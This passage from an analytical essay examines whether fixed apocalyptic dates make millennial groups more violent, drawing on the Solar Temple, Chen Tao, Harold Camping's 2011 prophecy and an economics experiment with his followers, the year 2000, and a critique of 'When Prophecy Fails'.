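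Pressure from outside increased at the same time. In 1991 Rose-Marie Klaus, whose husband had left her for a "cosmic marriage" to another woman in the order, took her complaints to an organisation that monitored cults, and later to the press. In March 1993 police in Quebec arrested two members for illegally buying three handguns with silencers, and charged Jouret as well. The court gave all three a year's unsupervised probation and ordered each to pay $1,000 to the Red Cross. The publicity ended Jouret's career as a lecturer and led to further defections and police investigations in other countries. Police who tapped his telephone heard him complain of tiredness and say that he wanted to leave the world.

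By 1994 Di Mambro was about 70 and had severe diabetes and incontinence. He had raised his daughter Emmanuelle as the messiah of the new age, but at twelve she was growing unruly and taking an interest in pop culture. So the order had all three of Walliss's crises at once. Walliss notes that escape from the physical world had always been part of the order's teaching, so the shift away from survival after Jouret's conviction was a change of emphasis. The leaders called their departure a "transit" to a higher world.

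The order of events suggests that the leaders changed their account of the end to fit a decision they were already making. Members had expected an ecological collapse since the mid-1980s, and for years they responded by farming and recruiting. They began to treat death as the way to escape only after the exposure, the defections and the conviction. Wessinger includes the Solar Temple among the groups that moved the expected end closer because they felt persecuted.

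The letters the order sent to explain the deaths support this reading. CDAMM's *Order of the Solar Temple*, an entry in an online dictionary of apocalyptic movements, gives their two main reasons as persecution and humanity's refusal to reach a higher consciousness. The exact dates that Wessinger quotes from the letters are all for past events. According to the letters, seven spiritual beings left the Great Pyramid on the night of 31 March 1993, and the last masters left the earth at 12.04 a.m. on 6 January 1994. The first date is 23 days after the arrests in Quebec, so it looks as though someone fitted the timetable of spiritual events to the order's own misfortunes.

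Religion.info's *Our Terrestrial Journey Is Coming to an End* (2003) quotes an even more telling tape, probably from the spring of 1994, in which Di Mambro and Jouret complain that the deaths at Waco had "beat us to the punch". Di Mambro says that they should have gone six months earlier, and promises something "even more spectacular". He was worried about losing an audience, not about missing a deadline. Six months before Waco would have been the autumn of 1992, before the arrests, so he may already have been thinking of departure, though he may also have been speaking purely with hindsight.

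The belief in a coming catastrophe still contributed to the deaths, because it let members see death as a rescue. A leader with the same humiliations but no such doctrine might have closed the order instead. It is also unclear whether the leaders had abandoned every other plan by the spring of 1994, since the inner circle was working on a successor organisation that summer. The evidence suggests that members could contemplate the "transit" because they expected an end, but it does not suggest that a change in the expected date forced them to carry it out.

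It is harder to judge how much outside pressure contributed. Dawson sees little effective opposition to the Solar Temple, though he says its members felt persecuted and thought their time was limited. Bitter Winter, an online magazine about religion, agrees that strong internal troubles can turn moderate opposition into a story of cosmic persecution, but points out that an international police action was more than moderate. Shortly after the deaths, a commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1994) raised the question of whether the Canadian prosecutions had encouraged the group to think the end was near. If they had, that belief resulted from the opposition, though the belief could still have hastened the deaths.

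The later deaths fit none of the explanations well. Di Mambro and Jouret were dead by 1995, so they had no authority to defend. The letters of 1994 had invited others to follow, so the solstice and the comet may have determined only when people accepted that invitation.

### God's appointment in Garland

Unlike the Solar Temple, Chen Tao, a Taiwanese group in Texas, had a precise date. Its leader, Hon-Ming Chen, settled with about 150 followers in Garland, near Dallas, because the name sounded like "God's land". He announced that God would appear on Channel 18 of television sets around the world at 12.01 a.m. on 25 March 1998, and would come to Chen's address at 10 a.m. on 31 March, looking exactly like Chen. Nuclear war would follow in 1999, and flying saucers would carry the faithful to safety. Chen said his followers could stone or crucify him if God failed to arrive.

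Heaven's Gate, which also expected a spacecraft, had ended in suicide a year earlier, and reporters came to Garland prepared to cover another suicide. The local police consulted Lonnie Kliever, a religion scholar at Southern Methodist University, who observed and interviewed the Garland group's members and advised both the police and the press. Wessinger followed the news, read the group's book and listed ten worrying signs and three reassuring ones.

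Four of the worrying signs concerned doctrine. Chen read biblical prophecy literally, divided the world into good and evil, and thought that devils possessed most people in East Asia. He also taught both reincarnation and a coming catastrophe, a combination that Wessinger thinks can make life on earth seem worth little. Another three concerned the group's situation. It had withdrawn to a refuge, it was small and new with no institutions to check its prophet's power, and it was the subject of frenzied media coverage. The remaining three came from the predictions themselves. Chen said that war would come in 1999 without fail, he had promised an impossible event for 31 March, and he had staked his life on it.

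Other signs were reassuring. Members answered questions openly and had appointed a spokesman. Their book condemned suicide as the work of devils and warned that it would damage a person's future lives. Wessinger did not trust this passage at first, because Heaven's Gate had also published a statement against suicide while redefining the word. Finally, the book mentioned God's arrival on 31 March but not the television broadcast, and she wondered whether Chen had added that earlier date to give himself a way out.

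When Channel 18 showed nothing unusual on 25 March, Chen told reporters to regard his other prediction as nonsense. Followers and onlookers gathered on 31 March anyway. He told them that God was present because all of them were God, and that they could shake God's hand by shaking their own. He offered himself for stoning, but his followers declined. By May about half of them had gone back to Taiwan because of visa problems, and the rest had moved with him to Olcott, New York, to wait for the saucers.

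The absence of violence in Garland suggests that a near and exact date is not enough to cause it. The case is weaker evidence that dates are harmless, because the police did not overreact, the *Dallas Morning News* reported carefully, and the members never felt that Americans were persecuting them. The date may have been dangerous only in combination with other pressures, but it did create one of them by attracting reporters.

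Wessinger's lists are also limited as a forecasting tool. The worrying signs outnumbered the reassuring ones by ten to three, yet nobody was hurt. She warns against treating such lists as predictions, but she doesn't weight the signs, and she published the lists after she knew the outcome. Her general list of reassuring characteristics is more useful to an officer deciding what to do. It describes a group that answers questions, takes part in the life of its neighbourhood, seeks converts without preaching hatred, and is free from hostile attacks, something the police partly control.

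### Telling the explanations apart

A specific date is neither necessary nor sufficient for a group to become lethal. Jonestown and the Solar Temple ended in deaths without one, and Chen Tao set a date but did not become lethal. By Walliss's standard, outside opposition is also neither necessary nor sufficient, so this does not show how much either factor contributes.

The explanations also overlap. Researchers could correctly class the deaths in the Ugandan case under "loss of authority" and still miss that failed dates contributed to that loss.

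Some invented figures show how large this mistake could be. Suppose that, with or without a date, 1% of apocalyptic groups with a secure leader turn violent and 10% of those in a crisis of authority do, and that naming a date doubles the chance of a crisis from 10% to 20%. Then 1.9% of the groups without a date turn violent (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%), and 2.8% of the groups with one do (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%). Anyone who compared only groups in crisis would conclude that dates made no difference, although naming a date had raised the risk by nearly half.

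If dates also intensify other strains, then dated groups in crisis should turn violent more often than undated groups in crisis. If dates are only triggers, both kinds of group should turn violent equally often, but the dated groups' violence should cluster around the date. These comparisons require records of groups that had the same troubles and hurt no one, not just a handful of famous disasters. Mayer reports that Bromley asked for more research on such cases.

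A date that no living leader has staked a reputation on, such as a round-numbered year, would help to separate the effects of urgency from those of lost authority. The timing of any change would also help, because a failed prophecy can discredit a prophet and cause a crisis only after its date has passed. The most informative case would be a group with a healthy, trusted leader, no serious opponents and a date still some months away. If its members were already giving away their houses or buying weapons, and similar groups without a date were not, the approaching date would be the most likely cause.

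## Does expecting a near end change what people do?

The Pew Research Center's *About four-in-ten U.S. adults believe humanity is living in the end times* (2022) describes a belief held by about 100 million American adults, so a loose expectation of this kind clearly doesn't make most of those who hold it dangerous. It might still affect how they judge risks, what they want governments to do or how they handle money. Researchers can measure these effects in ordinary believers, without starting from groups known for killings.

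### A survey of American beliefs

The most thorough study of this question is Billet, White and colleagues (2026), *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*. The psychologists developed a questionnaire through six pilot studies with 2,079 people in Canada and the United States, then surveyed 1,409 American adults after registering their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. The sample included Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. About a third of respondents believed the world would end within their lifetime.

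The questionnaire uses 25 items to measure five dimensions of belief. One is perceived closeness, or how soon a person thinks the end will come. Two concern its cause, which may be human action, a divine or supernatural power, or both. The other two are how much influence the person feels they have over the outcome and whether they think the end will be good or bad.

Each respondent then read about one kind of global risk, assigned at random from five: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological. Respondents rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it. *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (StudyFinds, 2026) lists some of these actions, including spending 10% of national income on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the current government.

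People who thought the end was close saw the risks as more severe and were more supportive of extreme action. In *Apocalypse now?*, a news release from the University of California, Irvine, Billet says this counts against the idea that such believers don't care about the future. Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that the dimensions of belief still predicted people's responses after the researchers controlled for conservatism and neuroticism, and that neither religious fundamentalism nor conspiratorial thinking explained the results.

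The effects are moderate. According to StudyFinds, end-of-world beliefs account for about 15% of the variation in how severe people think the risks are, and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they will tolerate. Those figures cover all five dimensions of belief together, so closeness alone accounts for at most that much. Even if closeness accounted for the whole 15%, its correlation with perceived severity would be about 0.39 (the square root of 0.15). In that case, if you picked two respondents at random, the one who thought the end was closer would see the greater risk about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. StudyFinds reports the direction of the effects on support for extreme action, but not their size.

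People who thought that God or another supernatural power would bring about the end were less willing to support extreme action against the risks, while people who felt they had some personal influence over the end were more willing. So two people who both expect the end within ten years may disagree sharply about what to do, depending on who they think controls it. People who thought the end would be a good thing also gave more support to such action, a result the researchers could not explain.

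This is evidence about imminence only in a very weak sense. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) gives the respondents' average age as 50, so for many of them an end "within my lifetime" could be thirty years off, and the finding is not evidence about people who expect the end on a particular date. It is also weak evidence about volatility. Spending 10% of national income is a budget decision, and martial law is a government measure. Overthrowing the government is much closer to what security agencies worry about, but ticking a box in favour of it takes no effort and doesn't commit anyone to taking part.

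It is also unclear what causes what. Years of worry about nuclear war may lead someone to rate the risk as severe, want drastic action and conclude that the world will end soon. Random assignment doesn't resolve this, because the researchers randomized which risk people read about, not their beliefs about the end. A better test would randomly assign some people to a treatment that makes them expect the end sooner, but such beliefs may be hard to shift in an online session. Good (2026), in *The Efflorescence of Apocalypticism*, tried varying how abstractly people were thinking and whether they were focused on avoiding losses or making gains. Neither had a statistically significant effect on belief in an imminent end or in the need to prepare for one.

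### Five dollars now or $500 later

Harold Camping's 2011 prophecy gave economists a chance to study people who expected the end on a specific date. Camping was the president of Family Radio, a Christian network with 164 stations and relays in the United States, and had answered listeners' questions about the Bible on air for decades. CDAMM's *Harold Camping* describes him as emotionally reserved and distrustful of frenzied speculation. His 1992 book suggested September 1994 as a possible date for the Rapture, when God would take the saved up to heaven, but he did not claim to be certain.

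Camping was certain that the end would begin on 21 May 2011. He dated Noah's flood to 4990 BC. In Genesis, God warns Noah that the rain will start in seven days, and another biblical passage compares a day to a thousand years. Camping concluded that the end would come 7,000 years after the flood, which is 2011 because there was no year zero. He expected those left behind to suffer for five months, until God destroyed the whole creation on 21 October. Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity, including about 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries.

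This is close to the informative case described at the end of the last section. Camping's followers trusted him, he faced no crisis of authority before the date, and his opponents were mostly other Christians who disagreed with his reading of the Bible. Seventh-day Adventists were a natural comparison group because they believe that Christ will return soon and picture Judgment Day much as Camping did, but hold that nobody can know the date.

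For *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, on 8 and 15 May, and another outside an Adventist church in San Francisco on 14 May. They got usable answers from 23 of Camping's followers and 29 Adventists. Each participant received $5 in cash for taking part, then chose between another $5 that day and a larger sum in four weeks, after the predicted Rapture.

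Participants looked at a picture of 50 balls, each marked with an amount from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 today. The researchers then tossed either one coin or four, depending on the participant's randomly assigned group. If every coin came up heads, they drew a ball from a bag. A participant who had circled the amount on the ball received a cheque for it, dated four weeks later. Otherwise the participant received a $5 cheque that could be cashed at once. Participants had no reason to exaggerate, because the ball set the amount and their answers determined only whether they would take it.

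The Adventists answered much as people do in laboratory studies of patience. Half of them would wait four weeks for $7 or less, and the average amount they required was about $20. Among Camping's followers, 22 out of 23 preferred $5 immediately to any later sum offered, including $500. The other would wait for $200.

Augenblick and colleagues use these answers to estimate how strongly the followers believed. Suppose a person thinks the world will carry on as usual with probability p, and would value a dollar in four weeks at δ dollars today if they were sure it would. That person is indifferent between $5 now and v dollars in four weeks when 5 = δpv. The typical Adventist's $7 gives δ = 5/7, assuming Adventists saw nothing special in the date. If followers were equally patient and would only just have accepted $500, then p = 5 ÷ (5/7 × 500), or 1.4%. Nearly all of them turned down even $500,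 so on these assumptions they were at least 98.6% sure that the world would not carry on as usual.

It is hard to argue that the followers were only pretending to believe in order to fit in, because they chose privately and could have earned real money by contradicting the prophecy. Some may have had doubts but refused to act on them. If you think that only complete faith will save you, circling $500 might feel like a confession of doubt. Refusing also cost fairly little. A participant who circled every amount above $5 would receive $79 on average if the draw took place, so insisting on $5 gave up about $74. Allowing for the coins, the expected loss was $37 for people with one coin and less than $5 for people with four. The two groups of followers behaved alike, but with so few people and such small sums, this doesn't show that they would have done the same with much more money at stake.

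The sample also has weaknesses. About half of the people who read the consent form declined to take part, some because the draw seemed like gambling or because they would not work on the sabbath. This probably removed some of the strictest believers from both groups. People also chose for themselves whether to follow Camping, and those who already found it easy to stake everything on one day may have been more likely to join him.

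On average, the Adventists put the chance of Judgment Day coming in their lifetime at about 40%, yet they valued next month's money normally. These answers are consistent, because a 40% chance spread evenly over 30 years comes to about 0.14% a month, which would add only a cent to the $7 price of a four-week wait. A belief like theirs could still affect whether someone saves for retirement, but a four-week experiment couldn't detect that effect. The date was the most obvious difference between the two groups' beliefs, and for Camping's followers it placed the entire risk within the next few weeks.

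Augenblick and colleagues mention press reports that some of Camping's followers spent their savings or wound down their businesses, and several participants told the researchers they were making similar decisions. Most participants had also spent a lot of time spreading the warning. The harm in these accounts is financial, and believers did it to themselves before the prediction failed. We would expect this behaviour if an approaching date makes people volatile.

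It also supports one step in the argument that a near end weakens deterrents. A person who values $500 next month at less than $5 today should care just as little about a prison sentence that begins next month. But weaker deterrents matter only for someone who has a reason to commit a crime. Camping taught that God would destroy the world and that people were saved through faith, so attacking anyone would have achieved nothing. Among Billet and colleagues' respondents, those who believed the end was up to God were also less willing to support extreme action. People who believed they had to fight in the last battle might discount the future just as heavily but behave very differently.

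The researchers also collected 1,538 messages from an online forum where followers discussed the prophecy, covering the month before the date and the month after. In the last days members wrote about faith and hope and said goodbye. Camping had said the Rapture would begin at sunset in New Zealand's time zone. Two hours after that sunset, the forum's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that the correct time was midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight came, someone pointed out that the calculation had ignored daylight saving time, which allowed another hour. Members kept proposing new times until 23 May, when Camping announced that a spiritual judgment had taken place.

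### The year 2000

The year 2000 was on everyone's calendar, and unlike Camping's date it had no single leader's reputation resting on it.

The security agencies expected trouble. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service quoted an estimate that about 400 of the world's roughly 1,200 active cults expected catastrophe around 2000. In the United States, the FBI's *Project Megiddo* described militia members and racist believers who were storing food, acquiring weapons and looking over possible targets. Walliss and Newport (2009), in *Apocalypse at the Millennium*, write that law enforcement agencies feared "a literal explosion of violence".

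Project Megiddo was more cautious than that. The Bureau had found "very few indications of specific threats", and judged that violence to mark the millennium was "just as likely to occur as not", a forecast that almost no outcome could have proved wrong. The report also gave dates a smaller role in groups with a messianic leader than its subject would suggest. It said the potential for violence in these groups depended almost entirely on the leader's whims, and that officers should watch for changes such as less Bible study and more physical training.

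Very little happened in the United States on New Year's Eve 1999. In *Anti-Semitic, Christian Identity Believers Surprised at Result of Y2K*, the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), which monitors American extremists, counted two major incidents that night. Someone toppled an 80-foot electrical tower in Bend, Oregon, and someone bombed an electrical transformer in upstate New York. Neither caused much disruption. The attackers had not been identified, so there is no evidence that they held apocalyptic beliefs.

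More had happened in December, when the authorities near Sacramento arrested two men over an alleged plot to blow up two huge propane tanks and provoke an uprising. In Florida, prosecutors charged a former militia leader with planning to steal explosives from National Guard armories. Several other arrests that month involved pipe bombs or explosives, but officials found nothing to connect them with the new year. In the Sacramento case, the date seems to have delayed the plot. According to court documents, one of the men wanted to wait and see what the end of the millennium brought.

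Most extremists did the same. They expected the government to use computer failures (the "Y2K bug") as an excuse for martial law and mass arrests, so they stocked up and stayed at home. One former militia leader sent an alert telling "all units" not to plan any offensive operations. Believing that disaster would come on 1 January made these people more defensive, at least for a few weeks.

Prevention may explain some of the quiet. The December arrests could have stopped attacks, and the SPLC thinks that publishing Project Megiddo scared many radical groups, who took it as preparation for a crackdown. The expectation may also have been much less common than the Canadian estimate implied. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *We're Still Here. Now What?*, Theodore Daniels, a folklorist who had spent eight years collecting the prophecies of such groups, said that most of the groups had never set a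 date. "Basically what they say is that it's going to be any day now." Wessinger headed her discussion of the new millennium "It Is Just an Arbitrary Date", and Robert Royalty, a scholar quoted in the Cult Education Institute's *Some believers waiting for apocalypse*, called 2000 "more of a secular apocalypse" and doubted that a prophet would choose it.

If they are right, the year 2000 was a poor test of how a group behaves when it has a date for the end. It was more useful for testing the agencies' fear that a famous date could set off groups that were already waiting. *Spectres and shadows* (2002), an article comparing the agencies' reports with the history of Aum Shinrikyo, argues that the agencies were wrong to assume that dates such as 2000 trigger millennial violence. It also rejects the idea, repeated in the Canadian paper, that Aum was trying to start a final war.

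A count that stops on New Year's Day 2000 leaves out the aftermath, including the mass deaths in the Ugandan movement that spring. Landes told Religion Watch that the danger is often greatest after the millennium has arrived and disappointment sets in. In *Millennialists delayed but not defeated*, Cimino (2000) reported in June that many forecasters had only scaled back their predictions, and leaders of the neo-Nazi Aryan Nations had been saying for some time that the millennium would really begin in 2001.

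The quiet new year is good evidence against the explosion of violence that the agencies feared, but lethal outbreaks are so rare that even a perfect record of the year would be poor evidence against a smaller effect. Suppose that 400 groups expected catastrophe around 2000, and that a group without a date has a 1 in 400 chance of killing people in a year. We should then expect one outbreak if dates make no difference and two if they double the risk. The chance of seeing no more than one outbreak is about 74% in the first case and 41% in the second, so a quiet year would do little to distinguish them. If a date gave each group a 1 in 10 chance of killing people, we should expect 40 outbreaks, which police and reporters could not have missed.

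### The groups nobody studied

Books about apocalyptic violence concentrate on groups that were violent. Walliss's *Apocalyptic Trajectories* (2004) covers six: Peoples Temple, the Branch Davidians, the Solar Temple, Heaven's Gate, Aum and the Ugandan movement. This approach, called selection on the outcome, is a sensible way to learn how a group came to kill, but it can't show how often groups with the same history didn't kill.

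To find out whether dates raise the risk, we would need to fill in four cells.

| | Had a date or deadline | Had no date |
|---|---|---|
| **Turned violent** | Aum, the Mecca rebels, the Ugandan movement. The large recent disasters are well known. | Peoples Temple, the Solar Temple in 1994. Also well known. |
| **Stayed peaceful** | Chen Tao, Camping's followers, Florence Houteff's followers in 1959. Many examples, but nobody knows the total. | Seventh-day Adventists today. Probably the largest cell, and nobody knows the total. |

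The top row is fairly complete for large disasters but not for small ones. A few groups are hard to place. Heaven's Gate could go in either column, since its members used a comet to choose the day of their deaths but expected the earth to be destroyed at no particular date.

To tell whether groups with a date for the end are more dangerous, we need to know how many peaceful groups had a date, as well as how many violent ones did. Suppose ten of 1,000 apocalyptic groups turn violent, and four of those ten had a date. If 400 of the 1,000 groups had a date, the risk is 1% with or without one. If only 100 did, the risk is 4% with a date (4 out of 100) and about 0.7% without (6 out of 900), so dated groups are six times as likely to turn violent. If 800 did, the risk is 0.5% with a date and 3% without, so dated groups are one-sixth as likely to turn violent.

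The evidence on peaceful groups is also skewed. A prophet who names a day attracts reporters, as Chen did in Garland, while a small group that has expected the end "any day now" for thirty years may never appear in a newspaper. A bottom row filled in from press reports will therefore contain too large a share of dated groups, which makes dates look safer than they are. The top row has the opposite bias, because investigators who go through a group's writings after a massacre may find a date that mattered little to its members.

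The same problem affects research on when groups turn violent. *The Life Course of Apocalyptic Groups* (Umbrasas, 2018) compares cases to see how long such groups last and when in their existence they turn to catastrophic violence, with the aim of helping the police and the military decide when to step in. It covers groups that are centrally focused on the end times or that try to bring them about in ways that break laws or social norms.

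Comparing violent groups in this way can show whether they tend to turn violent early or late, but an officer watching a group needs to know how likely a group of that age is to attack. Suppose five groups all turned violent in their tenth year. If only ten apocalyptic groups had ever lasted that long, the risk in that year would be 50 per cent. If 1,000 had, it would be half of one per cent, and raiding every group on its ninth anniversary would do far more harm than good. The calculation also has to account for groups that broke up earlier, such as in their third year, since they never had the chance to become violent in their tenth.

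Researchers could improve on this without counting every peaceful group. They could draw a sample of peaceful groups without regard to whether they had set a date, then compare how common dates were in that sample and among the known violent groups. In the example above, about 40% of the peaceful sample would have set a date if dates made no difference, about 10% if dates made violence more likely, and about 80% if they made it less likely. It would be hard to find a list to sample from that doesn't overrepresent famous groups. Daniels's collection, which he deposited in a library at the University of Pennsylvania, would be a reasonable place to start because he gathered much of it in the 1990s, before anyone knew how those groups would turn out.

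## What happens to commitment when the date passes

A few failed prophecies have ended in deaths, but most have not. The best-known study of what believers do after the date passes is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They predicted that people who had sacrificed a great deal for a prophecy, and who had other believers around them, would believe more firmly after it failed and try harder to win converts. If they were right, a failed date could make a group more volatile, because its members would be more committed than before and practised in dismissing contrary evidence.

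### The flood of December 1954

The argument relies on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with events. A man who quits his job because he thinks the world will end on Tuesday cannot get the job back on Wednesday, nor can he deny that the world is still there. He could conclude that he was wrong, but that would mean he gave up his job for nothing. Finding an explanation that saves the belief may hurt less. Winning converts would also help, because a belief seems more likely to be true when more people share it.

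Festinger and his colleagues expected this only under five conditions, which Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997) list in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*. Believers must be deeply convinced and must have acted on the belief in ways that are hard to undo. The prediction must be specific enough to fail clearly, and the evidence that it has failed must be undeniable. Believers must also have the support of fellow believers, because someone who faces the failure alone will probably give up.

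The psychologists found a small group near Chicago that seemed to fit. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, whom they called Marian Keech, was a housewife who believed that beings from other planets guided her hand to write messages. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Charles lost his job that December for promoting Martin's teachings too aggressively. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, writes that members prepared by removing all the metal from their clothes and practising a password, "I left my hat at home".

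The three psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe. On the night of the 20th, members waited in Martin's house, and she sent them outside more than once to meet saucers that did not come. Early the next morning she wrote down a new message saying the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members had turned away most reporters before that night, but now they called the press themselves and announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve, hoping the saucers would arrive late. This sudden interest in publicity was the book's main evidence that a failed prophecy makes believers recruit.

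### What the researchers left out

Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, compared the book with the researchers' own notes, which he found in a recently unsealed box of Festinger's papers. He concludes that every major claim in the book is false and that its authors knew it.

The theory requires recruiting to increase after the failure, so it matters how much the group had done before. The book describes two press releases, a few talks and little else, but Kelly found much more. In the spring of 1954 Martin was already receiving messages to "spread the news", and other messages gave Lillian Laughead the job of sending copies to flying-saucer clubs across the country. The magazine *Roundhouse* printed Charles Laughead's first letter in September and a sequel in October, although the book says that none of the fifty or more people who received the first letter published it. Martin also believed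 that the local police were watching her because of her work with high-school students.

The psychologists judged similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell them cemetery plots, and the psychologists treated this as part of a period of little recruiting. On 18 December she lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, and they presented this as vigorous recruiting.

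Some of Kelly's evidence can be read another way. Riecken's note about "a great deal of proselytizing" dates from 18 December, after the saucers had failed to appear once, so a defender of the book could count the proselytizing as a response to disappointment. But disappointment can't explain the spring messages or the letters in *Roundhouse*.

After the flood failed to arrive, the new enthusiasm lasted only a few days. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no leadership and no sign of recruiting, and the group soon dispersed. Festinger and his colleagues blamed outside pressure. On 27 December the police threatened to come to the house, a court took custody of the Laugheads' youngest daughter because of accusations that her father was insane, and Martin left the area to avoid a mental hospital. These troubles came so soon after the failed prediction that nobody can fully separate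 their effects from those of the failure. Still, the observer visited two days before the police warning, which favours Kelly's view that the group was already falling apart.

Riecken's own conduct makes it even harder to learn anything from the night of the failure. Martin called him Brother Henry and told him he was God's favourite son. Riecken wrote in his notes that he could have taken over the movement if he had brought it a message. When the saucers didn't come, Martin first offered a different explanation. Riecken mocked it as "pretty dense" and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead answered that he had "cut every bridge" and could not let himself doubt. Riecken then went back inside and declared his doubts gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin brightened and began to write the message about the light.

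Laughead's answer, that he had given up too much to be wrong, is almost a statement of the theory. But he gave it to a man the group revered, who was begging him for reassurance.

Other observers interfered as well. One told the Laugheads that she had dreamed of a luminous man who saved her from a flood, and Martin took the story as independent confirmation of her prophecy. The same observer faked messages from space for another member. When a psychologist came to check on the Laugheads' children, the observer told her to stop her investigation.

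### What is left of the theory

Kelly's account of the recruiting is better supported than his account of what Martin believed afterwards. In 1955 Martin told a flying-saucer magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and Charles Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Kelly treats her remark as a recantation, but neither of them said the prophecy had been false, and reinterpreting a failed rescue as a spiritual one is a way of reducing dissonance. Martin's later silence about the prediction is better evidence for his view. She taught for decades as Sister Thedra, and none of the 24 books her followers compiled from her teachings defends the prediction or the message that explained its failure.

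Martin and the Laugheads never stopped believing in contact with aliens. All three went on to study messages from space in Latin America, and the Laugheads waited for another saucer in May 1955 because a different psychic had told them it would come. Melton (1985) opens *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* with a message that Martin passed on more than thirty years after the flood she predicted failed to come. It warns of fires and raging floods and promises that the obedient will not be harmed.

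Whether this counts against Kelly depends on which belief the followers should have given up. Kelly argues that believing in flying saucers after 1954 is not the same as believing in Martin's prophecy. He takes this standard from Festinger's own examples, where nobody expected the followers of a failed Christian prophet to give up Christianity. That seems a fair test of the book. But the wider belief matters more to anyone worried about what disappointed people will do next, because it left the Laugheads ready to accept another prediction within five months.

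The theory of cognitive dissonance doesn't depend on Martin's group. *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) objects that scholars have reduced the study to one claim, that believers recruit after a failure. Festinger also predicted that believers would explain the failure away, and later cases support that prediction much better. Psychologists have mostly tested the theory in laboratories, and Decoding the Gurus' *Decoding Academia 34*, a podcast episode about the dispute, weighs Kelly's findings against that work. In the classic 1959 experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students to tell someone that a dull task was enjoyable. Students who received $1 later rated the task more highly than students who received $20. The usual explanation is that $1 was too little to justify the lie, so the students who received it changed their opinion of the task.

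The laboratory evidence also has problems. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues published a test that 39 laboratories had carried out with 4,898 participants. Some participants wrote an essay against their own opinion after the experimenters stressed that they were free to refuse, while others were given little choice. The theory predicts that people who chose freely will move further toward the essay's position, because they have no one else to blame for what they wrote. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups.

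People who argued against their own opinion ended up closer to the essay's position than people who wrote about something neutral, but they may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments. Writing an essay requires little sacrifice, so we can learn little from this result about a doctor who has lost his job. Still, it makes the laboratory work a weaker substitute for Martin's case than it seemed a few years ago.

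### Two groups in fallout shelters

Researchers who looked for a burst of recruiting in other groups mostly failed to find it. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden (1962) studied an American Pentecostal church that expected a nuclear attack because of what its prophet had said. On 4 July about 135 members went into fallout shelters, and 103 of them stayed for 42 days, until the prophet told them to come out. They said God had been testing their faith, and they still thought war was near. Yet they made no effort to win converts, even though reporters gave them plenty of chances.

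That looks like firm belief without recruiting, but Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins (1983), in *When The Bombs Drop*, doubt that the belief was firm. Hardyck and Braden relied on interviews after the event, when people may say what they think a believer ought to say. It is also unclear how badly the prophecy failed, since Melton reports that when members went back to the recorded utterances, they decided that none had predicted an imminent attack.

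Balch and colleagues observed a failed prophecy as it happened, in the Baha'is Under the Provisions of the Covenant, a sect in Missoula, Montana, that the main Baha'i religion disowns. Its leader, Leland Jensen, was a chiropractor who had gone to prison for sexually molesting a fifteen-year-old patient and decided there that he was a figure foretold in the Bible. He announced that nuclear war would begin at 5.55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. About 150 people in four states planned to take shelter. Some had moved almost 2,000 miles to be near him, and many ran up shelter bills they later struggled to pay. The sect met all five of Festinger's conditions.

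In the main shelter, nobody remarked on it when 5.55 passed. Later that evening a large party went out to a restaurant and ate mostly in silence. Jensen moved the predicted date of the war to 7 May and then to 22 or 23 May, but few members believed in the second date and apparently none in the third. At a feast on 16 May he told them to teach as they never had before and brought a box of books for them to hand out, but nobody took one. The sect had always recruited energetically, but it hardly did so all summer.

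About 80 people attended the feast on the eve of the predicted war. Thirty-six came on 16 May and 11 on 27 September. These figures exaggerate the loss of faith, because some of the 80 were friends and relatives who had never really believed. After six months, Balch and colleagues found only four people in Missoula who had rejected Jensen, though three of them had been central members. Outside Montana nearly everyone rejected him, including the entire Arkansas group, but this finding is based on only eight interviews.

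The failure did change how members behaved. They quarrelled over borrowed tools and open shelter doors, two members of the shelter committee fought briefly, and several people moved away to escape the gossip. Many said they were burnt out. This volatility was mild and directed at one another, and it came from the loss of a shared purpose rather than from stronger conviction.

Balch and colleagues think the outcome depends on the conditions in which people experience the failure. The Pentecostals had strong leaders in each shelter and an intercom between them, so an explanation could reach everyone quickly. They also faced the press together, which pressures people to declare a faith they may not feel. Jensen had made no plans for keeping in touch with his scattered followers, and they didn't meet as a group for more than two weeks. Balch and colleagues also cite Martin's group as one that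 a quick explanation kept together, but that example now looks mistaken. Jensen's sect is a better comparison, since members who lived near him and one another mostly stayed, while the distant groups collapsed.

### Do groups usually survive?

Many scholars have sided with Festinger on whether groups survive a failed date, though a group can survive without recruiting. Melton argues that outsiders mistake a prediction for the purpose of a group. Members also share a view of the universe, rituals and friendships, so a failed date tests the group without removing its reason to exist. In his view, such tests tend to strengthen religious groups. Dawson reviewed studies of 13 groups and counted 12 as having survived at least to some degree. He found five patterns: surviving and starting to recruit, surviving and recruiting as before, surviving but recruiting less, surviving without recruiting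 at all, and neither surviving nor recruiting.

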